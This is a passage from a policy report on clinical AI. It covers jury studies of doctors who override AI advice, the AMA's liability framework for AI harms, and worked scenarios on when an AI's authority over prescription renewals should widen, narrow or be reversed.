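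When the AI recommended standard care, jurors judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not protected in the same way. Neither theory fits these results perfectly. Jurors seem to give doctors credit both for giving standard care and for agreeing with the AI, so a doctor who rejects the AI's advice to give standard care gets credit only for the first.

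In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues isolated the effect of the override. They described a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants read that an AI had missed it too, and others that the AI had found it.

| | Sided with the patient when the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when the AI found it |
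|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so disagreeing with a correct AI made the radiologist look worse. But agreeing with a mistaken AI gave limited protection, since at least half the participants still sided with the patient.

These figures give a rough idea of how strongly the law might discourage overrides. Let *q* be the doctor's estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong, and assume that either kind of mistake would harm the patient equally and lead to a lawsuit equally often. Following the AI loses a lawsuit with probability 0.50*q*, using the brain-bleed figures, and overriding it loses one with probability 0.73(1 − *q*). Overriding is legally safer only if

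0.50*q* > 0.73(1 − *q*)

which means *q* must exceed about 59%. With the lung cancer figures it must exceed about 55%. The patient would be better off with an override as soon as *q* passed 50%. So the doctor has a legal reason to go along with the AI in cases where *q* is between 50% and 59%. That is a real distortion, but "terrible" seems too strong a word for it.

The true pressure could be greater, because juries rarely see a doctor's successful overrides. A patient whom the doctor saved from the AI's mistake has no reason to sue, so nearly all the overrides that reach court are bad ones. On the other hand, the participants in both experiments answered alone and online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. A good lawyer would also tell them how often the AI raises false alarms, which might make ignoring it seem more reasonable.

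### Whether doctors would disappear

Malpractice law can't push doctors out of decisions that other laws reserve for them, as Texas's review rule and the federal prescription requirement do. As long as those rules stand, doctors will more likely stay involved but stop disagreeing with the AI. A busy doctor who knows that jurors punish overrides can sign whatever the AI proposes.

Requiring a physician's participation would not fix this unless the law also protected reasonable overrides. Froomkin and colleagues recognise the problem and call for new rules to balance human judgement against the individual patient's interest in the best outcome. The law could protect a doctor who notes a specific reason when overriding the AI, such as a symptom missing from the record, even if the decision turns out badly.

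They also assume that a doctor's participation is worth having in every case, which trials of doctors working with AI have put in doubt. And their remedy would make it illegal for a rural clinic without a doctor to use AI, even if patients would otherwise get no care.

The danger of a monoculture seems more convincing than the claim that the law makes it inevitable, but preventing it could take much less work than involving a doctor in every case. In breast screening and prescription renewals, later cancers and potassium results show whether the AI was right, regardless of what the doctor thought. The loop that worries Froomkin and colleagues can occur only where the AI's diagnosis is also the final record of what was wrong with the patient, as it might be for a headache that goes away. For such conditions, a hospital could have doctors diagnose a small random sample of patients without seeing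 the AI's answer. If an AI misdiagnosed 500 patients a year in the same way, a 2% sample would include about ten of them, perhaps enough to notice a pattern. The sampling would also keep a few doctors practiced at diagnosis.

### The AMA's liability brief

The AMA's second framework, published on 29 October 2026, starts from responsibility instead of from the standard of care. Responsibility should follow authority, information and the ability to prevent harm. The result is a division among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. It covers AI's decisions and actions as well as its failures, Muoio (2026) reports in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

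The AMA also objects to indemnification clauses in developers' contracts. Under such a clause, a hospital or practice promises to reimburse the developer for the cost of lawsuits. If a court awarded a patient $1 million and held the developer 80% responsible and the clinic 20%, the clinic would owe its own $200,000 and then have to repay the developer's $800,000. The clinic would end up paying the full $1 million however the court divided responsibility, and the developer would have less reason to fix the fault. A large hospital can refuse such a contract, but a three-doctor practice probably can't, unless a law makes the clause unenforceable.

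### One wrong renewal

An AI working without prior review renews a patient's lisinopril for 90 days. A blood test the week before had shown a dangerously high potassium level, and ten days later the patient is hospitalized with an abnormal heart rhythm. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA asks who would bear the burden in a case like this. The three tests give different answers depending on why the AI renewed the prescription.

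| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Who would bear most of the responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The result was in the record, but the AI ignored it | The developer, by testing for this error | Developer |
| The developer required a link to laboratory results, but the clinic never switched it on | The clinic | Health system |
| The AI sent the doctor a warning, and the doctor did nothing | The doctor, or the clinic if it sent the doctor hundreds of warnings a day | Physician, perhaps with the health system |
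| The result was at another hospital, and the AI relied on the patient's memory | The developer and the clinic, by insisting on a recent result | Developer and health system |

A physician who is named on a prescription but does not review it beforehand has formal authority but no information about the patient and no chance to stop the renewal. The AMA's tests would therefore assign that physician little of the blame. That seems right, provided the physician had no reason to think the system was unsafe when agreeing to be named on its prescriptions.

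The last row of the table shows a gap in any fault-based approach. A careful doctor covering for a colleague might also have renewed the drug on the patient's word. If courts hold the AI to that doctor's standard, nobody was negligent and the patient gets no compensation. Courts could hold it to a higher standard, because software can easily request outside records for every patient and a busy doctor can't. Slides published by the State of Utah list liability and any emerging AI standard of care among the matters that "remain unsettled".

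Liability is also hard to prove, because the patient doesn't know which row of the table applies. The developer and the clinic hold the records that would settle the question, and each has an incentive to blame the other. The patient may have to sue all three parties and wait while their experts dispute who was responsible.

Bressman and colleagues propose a simpler rule, which would make developers liable for autonomous AI in lower-risk work. Medical Dialogues suggests that this clarity would help a market for AI insurance develop. An insurer can price a policy more easily if it knows in advance who will pay. The AMA's approach is fairer to a developer whose customer never switched on the laboratory link. A state could get most of both advantages by having the developer's insurer compensate the patient first and then use the AMA's tests to recover the money from the clinic or the doctor.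 The patient would be paid sooner, and the dispute over control would be between companies that can afford it.

### The profession's interest

The AMA represents doctors, whose work AI might replace, and its critics think this explains its position. The first version of the Cicero Institute's model bill included a finding, titled "Anti-Protectionism", that rules must not protect "the economic interests of human incumbents". A rule that only doctors may direct clinical AI does protect their income, whether or not it also protects patients.

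The AMA also supports an approach that "limits physician liability for AI errors and performance issues", as it told the White House in its response on AI policy. A critic could read the two positions together as doctors wanting to keep control of AI while other people pay for its mistakes.

The AMA replies that patients need a physician who understands their individual circumstances. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in June that "AI has enormous potential in healthcare, but it cannot replace physician judgment." The AMA's August framework on the physician's role, as quoted by Axios, accepts that "individual tasks will evolve as technology advances", and the AMA does not claim that every task must stay with doctors. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities, including preserving trust through human connection and exercising clinical judgement, according to *Defining the Physician’s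 Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, published by the Digital Medicine Society, which helped the AMA develop the framework. The AMA also argues, plausibly, that doctors hesitate to use AI when they might have to pay for faults they can't detect. A doctor can't inspect a language model, and making the doctor pay for its hidden faults would do little to get them fixed.

The AMA's own liability tests make it harder to sustain the charge that it wants control without liability. If responsibility follows authority, doctors who direct every AI tool, as the June resolution demands, must accept more of the blame when one goes wrong, and can avoid that blame only by giving up some authority. For a given task, the AMA can consistently ask for more control or less liability, but not both.

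The AMA's motive matters less than whether it would accept an unwelcome result. The October framework implies that a renewal service should have authority to renew prescriptions if it meets a demanding threshold in a test with outside reviewers and enough patients to reveal rare harms. The June resolution implies that even then the service should wait for a doctor's direction. If the AMA followed the October framework in that case, it would have a good answer to the accusation of protectionism.

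## Three scenarios, and how each arrangement would move authority

Utah's AI office, the supporters of federal licences, the Cicero Institute and the AMA all want how much an AI may do to depend on evidence. But a rule that suits today's evidence may not suit next year's, and forecasts offer little guidance. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) describes a poll of 348 LinkedIn users about when the FDA might let AI prescribe without human intervention. 36% said never and 34% said within two to five years. The sample is not representative, but a state that built its rules around either answer would be badly placed if the other proved right. Some oil companies and water managers, who have faced the same difficulty for decades, plan for several futures at once.

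### How Shell prepared for an oil crisis

Pierre Wack led the planners who studied the business environment at the oil company Shell from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that most forecasts assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they work well for years but fail when a major change makes them most necessary. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

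Shell's planners began by separating what was already certain from what was not. Heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, predictably floods towns downstream a few days later. The oil market looked similar in the early 1970s. Demand was growing quickly and spare capacity was running out, while countries such as Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to pump more. The planners concluded that prices would rise sharply, though they could not say when or by how much. Their 1972 scenarios put the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

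Wack's team also wrote a "three-miracles" scenario, in which oil stayed plentiful. It required large discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters who were happy to run down their reserves, and no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. The scenario showed managers how much their existing plans took for granted. A clinical AI plan with no provision for withdrawing the AI also takes a good deal for granted, including that no update will make the AI worse and that doctors will still be able to do the work.

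The 1972 scenarios impressed Shell's managers, but no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that scenarios achieve little unless they change how decision-makers picture the world. He ran the programme, so his account is not independent, and one company's experience can't show that the method usually works. A 2013 history in Harvard Business Review agrees that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future.

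Developers will replace their clinical AI models, and doctors who stop doing a task will get less practice at it. It is much less certain whether a doctor's review will improve a particular AI's decisions, or how quickly doctors could resume the work.

### Tipping points and triggers

Water managers have gone further than Shell in linking scenarios to decisions, because they must build flood defences before they know how far the sea will rise. Haasnoot (2012) describes plans with signposts and triggers, which are conditions specified in advance for reconsidering a policy. A policy reaches an adaptation tipping point when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets its objectives. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) sets out a plan as a map of routes, like a metro map, with initial actions, options for later, and signals for when to change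 routes.

The trigger for returning renewals to doctors has to come before the AI becomes as unsafe as they are, because detecting the decline and bringing doctors back takes time. Suppose doctors issue 10 dangerous lisinopril renewals in every 10,000. An AI starts at 4 and gets worse by 1 each month, so after six months it is no safer than the doctors. If test results arrive a month late and the clinic needs two months to bring doctors back, the trigger has to be 7 per 10,000. A clinic that waited for a test result of 10 would give patients worse care than they had before the AI for three months.

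The comparison with flood defences is limited because seas rise slowly, while a software update can make an AI much worse overnight. No trigger gives warning of that, so the clinic needs a replacement ready before anything goes wrong.

The three scenarios below are original to this report and have no probabilities attached. In each, a health system makes 100,000 decisions of one kind a year, such as prescription renewals. Physicians working alone get 10% of them wrong, and at launch the AI gets 7% wrong. For simplicity, the median physician's error rate is also 10%.

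### Scenario A: the AI is better and review still helps

Scenarios A and B use the same AI. In scenario A, reviewing doctors correct 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct decisions. In scenario B, they correct 30% and wrongly override 5%, the same rates as in the earlier example of harmful review.

| Decisions per year | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors before review | 7,000 | 7,000 |
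| Errors that doctors correct | 2,800 | 2,100 |
| Correct decisions that doctors spoil | 930 | 4,650 |
| Errors after review | 5,130 | 9,550 |

A trial comparing the AI with physicians would give the same result in both scenarios, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether to keep the doctors' review. The most useful signal is the share of overrides that are right. Review improves accuracy when that share is more than half, because doctors then correct more decisions than they spoil. The share is 75% in scenario A and 31% in scenario B.

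This share is fairly easy to measure. Outside experts could estimate it to within about 9 percentage points by judging 100 overrides without knowing which answer came from the AI. Doctors in scenario A would override the AI 100 times in about 2,700 decisions, or ten days' work for this health system. The slow part is waiting for blood tests or hospital admissions that show who was right.

An advisory role is right for the AI in scenario A. Doctors make the final decision, and patients have 1,870 fewer errors a year than they would with the AI alone. But at two minutes a decision, the review takes about 3,300 hours a year, nearly the full working time of two doctors, and it takes roughly 53 reviews to prevent one error. A health system with very few doctors might reasonably have them review only the decisions the AI marks as uncertain, so that they can see more patients.

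The AI's authority should widen for one group of decisions at a time, when fewer than half of doctors' overrides in that group are right and doctors are not catching dangerous errors. It should narrow if the AI's error rate, measured before review, rises above 10%, or if the AI misses more dangerous cases than physicians do. Withdrawing the AI's authority is easy in this scenario because doctors still look at every case. But managers might see a high agreement rate and give each doctor more decisions to review, until doctors approve nearly everything. A regulator could watch for this by timing each review and adding invented patients with known dangers to the queue.

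### Scenario B: the AI is better and review lowers accuracy

In scenario B, review adds 2,550 errors a year and leaves patients only slightly better off than if physicians did all the work. In their *JAMA* essay, Emanuel and his co-authors expect something like this in some areas of medicine by 2030. John Whyte of the AMA replied, according to Axios, that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. That distinction may matter in licensing law, but it does not help a patient whose doctor has overruled a correct answer from the AI.

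Before removing the doctors, a health system should try changing how they review. Doctors who see the AI's reasons, or who must write down what the AI missed, might wrongly override it less often. If the rate of wrong overrides fell from 5% to 1%, review would cut errors to 5,830, well below the AI's 7,000. The Stanford trial in which physicians and AI criticised each other's diagnoses gives some reason to think the method of review matters.

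If better review does not help, the AI should become autonomous, with doctors checking a sample of decisions afterwards and taking the cases it refers to them. A sensible trigger would be two consecutive audits in which fewer than half of the overrides were right, including the overrides of decisions that could cause serious harm. The regulator could end prior review for the lowest-risk patients first, and should restore it if the AI's error rate in the audited sample rises above the doctors' rate.

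If doctors stopped reviewing decisions before they took effect, there would be no overrides, and the regulator could no longer tell whether review had become useful again. The health system could avoid this by still sending a random 2% of decisions to doctors for prior review. This sample would produce about 135 overrides a year, enough to distinguish a share of 31% from one of 75%.

Scenario B also makes the right to a human review less helpful to patients. Under the Cicero Institute's bill, a company offering supervised autonomous AI must tell patients that they can ask for a human review, which may cost more or take longer. In scenario B, patients who asked for one would get a worse decision on average. They should still have the right to ask, since some will have information that the AI lacks, but the company should tell them how often reviews have helped.

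### Scenario C: the AI gets worse after doctors have lost skill

For the first 18 months, scenario C looks like scenario B. The AI performs well, the health system makes it autonomous, and physicians move to other work. Then the AI's error rate doubles to 14%. The physicians, who used to get 10% of these decisions wrong, now get 13% wrong because they are out of practice. Returning all the work to them would only reduce errors from 14,000 to 13,000 a year.

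Early success does not rule out scenario C. In a review of AI already in clinical use, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) report that specialist-level results on defined tasks do not consistently hold in real clinics. They also estimate that about 60% of AI pilots fail to reach sustained use. That figure is weaker evidence for scenario C than it may appear, because hospitals also abandon pilots that cost too much or don't fit how their staff work.

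A software update is the easier cause to detect. The company can run the new version on stored cases before releasing it, and a sudden rise in errors after a release date points to the update. The health system can audit 500 random decisions a month and set the trigger at 50 errors. At a 7% error rate, this would give a false alarm in about one month in a hundred. If the rate rose to 14%, the first full month's audit would be more than 99% likely to detect the increase.

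A change in the mix of patients can do the same damage even if the software stays the same. Suppose the AI is right for 95% of patients with complete records and 75% of those without. At launch, 10% of patients have incomplete records, so the AI is right 93% of the time. Then a nearby clinic closes, and its former patients arrive without their histories.

| Patients with incomplete records | AI's overall accuracy |
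|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 45% | 86% |

When 25% of records are incomplete, the AI is only as accurate as the physicians were before launch. Tests on stored cases would not reveal the decline, because the AI performs as well as ever on the old mix of patients. But anyone can count incomplete records as patients arrive, without waiting to learn which decisions were mistaken. A trigger at 20% would give the health system some time to act.

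The fitting response would be to limit the AI to deciding for patients with complete records. Mesko thinks an AI that prescribes alone must recognise when a case needs a human. If this one referred every patient with an incomplete record, it would still be right for 95% of the rest. Its referral rate would rise from 10% to 45%, and that rise would be the warning sign. Doctors would have over four times as many referrals, and they might be less skilled than before.

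After a bad update, the quickest remedy is to restore the previous version, provided the company can still run it. Prior review is weaker in scenario C than in A because doctors who have lost skill may miss more of the AI's errors. The health system should therefore have doctors handle some decisions unaided from the beginning, and switch the AI off for a day every few months to check that they can cope without it. The AI should not get wider authority until it has come through at least one major update and the doctors have passed such a test.

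### What the four arrangements would do

The table compares the four arrangements. The AMA itself can't grant or withdraw an AI's authority, so the last row depends on whoever adopts its framework.

| | Test | Who measures | Who can widen authority | Who can withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's Doctronic pilot | Agreement with physicians on renewals | Company physicians; the state has begun an independent review | State AI office, for each drug group | State AI office, for any reason | Monthly reports; the office can act at any time |
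| Federal licensing plan | Exam scores, then supervised cases | Exam organisers, then supervising clinicians | New federal office | New federal office, with states handling some enforcement | Continuous monitoring; the licence ends after one or two years |
| Cicero Institute's model bill | Performance against a reasonably prudent provider | Mainly the company | State licensing director | State licensing director, with written findings | Annual reports; no deadline for reporting harmful events |
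| AMA framework | Evidence for each function, before and during use | Whoever a state or hospital appoints | State or hospital | State or hospital | Up to the state or hospital |

In scenario A, the main danger is removing useful review. The model bill lets a company apply for full autonomy once its AI equals or exceeds human benchmarks, and the AI in scenario A would qualify. The director would compare the AI with doctors, but the practical choice is between the AI alone and the AI with a doctor's review. Granting the application would add 1,870 errors a year. The federal plan has the same weakness if the office licenses every AI that passes. Bergman's rural clinic may have no doctor to review the AI's work, so comparing the AI with weeks of waiting makes more sense there.

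Utah collects some of the evidence needed to tell scenario A from scenario B. Healthesystems, a pharmacy services company, says Doctronic's monthly reports in phase one must list the renewals requested, accepted and denied, along with the supervising physician's decisions. The state can therefore count how often the physician overrides Doctronic, but needs a separate judgement of whether those overrides were right.

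Based on agreement rates reported by Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic's second physicians sided with the first physician in only about a third of the disputed renewals, close to the share of correct overrides in scenario B. This early hint would be a poor reason to end review, because many of the first physicians had only wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding.

The AMA's June resolution would keep a doctor in charge in all three scenarios. That is right in A, but in B patients would get less accurate decisions, and in C they would be only partly protected, because a doctor who approves the AI's decisions for years can lose skill too. The October framework could handle all three, as long as the people applying it ask for evidence about the doctor's review as well as about the AI.

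In scenario C, the arrangements differ mostly in speed. At a 14% error rate, the AI makes about 330 more errors a month than the physicians did before launch. If the decline began just after a report, Utah would receive figures showing it within about a month. A director who relied on the model bill's annual reports might not see it until the AI had made 4,000 extra errors. A federal office that waited for a two-year licence to expire could allow 8,000, though the plan's continuous monitoring should prevent that.

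The bill gives the director some means of acting sooner. The director may suspend a licence when data show "model drift" or worsening safety, and companies must report near misses and serious malfunctions as well as harm. An AI's authorised scope must also match the technical specifications and training data the company submitted, so the director could argue that a substantially retrained model may not practise until the company resubmits it. This could be the bill's best protection against a bad update, but it would not address a change in patients.

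Utah can respond without proving a breach. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it may require modifications if it observes risks that warrant them, and it can end the agreement. Deskilling is not yet a serious problem there because other doctors still renew most of the state's prescriptions. It would become one if AI handled most renewals, and by then the office might hesitate to use its power. Nolla's agreement is better suited to scenario C because a severe injury automatically restores full review. But an AI that made many more minor errors might never trigger that rule.

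The office in the federal plan cannot respond to anything yet, because Congress would first have to create it. Meanwhile, states are considering more than 250 bills that affect clinical AI, according to Penn LDI, so they will probably make most of these decisions for some years.

The AMA's liability framework would also treat the two causes of decline differently. The developer should bear most of the cost of a bad update, because it could have tested the new version first. If performance declines because the patient population has changed, the health system should bear more of the cost, since it knows which patients it treats.

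### What it is worth to be able to change back

A health system that has to choose before it knows how accurate an AI is can switch completely, run a pilot, or wait. The value of each option depends on whether the health system can reverse its choice later. Suppose again that it makes 100,000 decisions a year and its physicians get 10% wrong. There is a 70% chance that the AI gets 7% wrong and a 30% chance that it gets 14% wrong, and the health system will learn which error rate is correct after using the AI for a year.

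If the AI is good, a full switch avoids 3,000 errors a year. If it is bad, the switch adds 4,000. The expected gain in one year is

0.7 × 3,000 − 0.3 × 4,000 = 900

An irreversible switch therefore avoids an expected 1,800 errors over two years. A switch can be irreversible even if the law allows a return to physicians, because a clinic that has dismissed its doctors may be unable to go back. A pilot gives the AI 5,000 decisions in the first year, and the health system adopts the AI in the second year only if it is good. A reversible switch gives the AI all the decisions in the first year, then returns them to physicians if it is bad.

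| Errors avoided over two years | If the AI is good | If the AI is bad | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible full switch | 6,000 | −8,000 | 1,800 |
| Pilot, then a choice | 3,150 | −200 | 2,145 |
| Reversible full switch | 6,000 | −4,000 | 3,000 |

Being able to undo the full switch is worth 1,200 errors, the difference between 1,800 and 3,000. The pilot is much safer if the AI is bad, but if the AI is good, patients suffer 2,850 errors in the first year that a full switch would have prevented. Cautious regulators can easily overlook those errors. Shell's planners made a similar calculation when they asked how much the company would regret preparing for an oil crisis that arrived 5 or 15 years late.

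The reversible switch beats the pilot only when the expected first-year gain is positive. With these error rates, that requires more than a 57% chance that the AI is the good one. A regulator who thought the odds were even should choose the pilot.

Getting results sooner would help more than switching fully at the start. If three months were enough to tell a good AI from a bad one, a pilot on the same scale would avoid an expected 3,686 errors over the two years, more than a reversible full switch with annual results. The pilot would cover only 1,250 decisions in those three months, but that would be enough to tell the two apart, because a good AI would make about 88 errors and a bad one about 175.

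Deskilling makes a full switch harder to undo. If physicians get 12% of decisions wrong when they take the work back, the expected gain from the reversible switch falls from 3,000 to 2,400. Once their error rate passes about 12.9%, the pilot is better, and at 14% going back to physicians achieves nothing. The pilot is also better if the clinic needs more than about eight and a half months to bring its physicians back.

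The health system could protect itself by leaving 10% of decisions with physicians throughout. If this were enough to maintain their skill, the expected gain would be 2,700 errors avoided, compared with 1,800 for a full switch to AI if physicians later returned with a 14% error rate. However, no study, including the Polish colonoscopy study, has established how much practice physicians need to keep their skill.

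Severe harm changes the ranking faster. Suppose a bad AI's errors do twice as much damage on average as a physician's, perhaps because the AI overlooks kidney failure. If a typical physician's error counts as one unit of harm, the expected results are as follows.

| Harm avoided over two years | Equal harm per error | A bad AI's errors do twice the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible full switch | 1,800 | −6,600 |
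| Pilot, then a choice | 2,145 | 1,935 |
| Reversible full switch | 3,000 | −1,200 |

The reversible switch is now worse than leaving everything with physicians, even though the AI is probably good, because switching back cannot undo a year of serious injuries. The pilot loses only a tenth of its value. It becomes the better choice once a bad AI's errors are about 21% more harmful than a physician's. For acne creams, where most mistakes do little lasting damage, a health system with enough doctors in reserve could reasonably switch quickly and change back if necessary. For chest pain, it should start with a small pilot, even if it is fairly confident in the AI.
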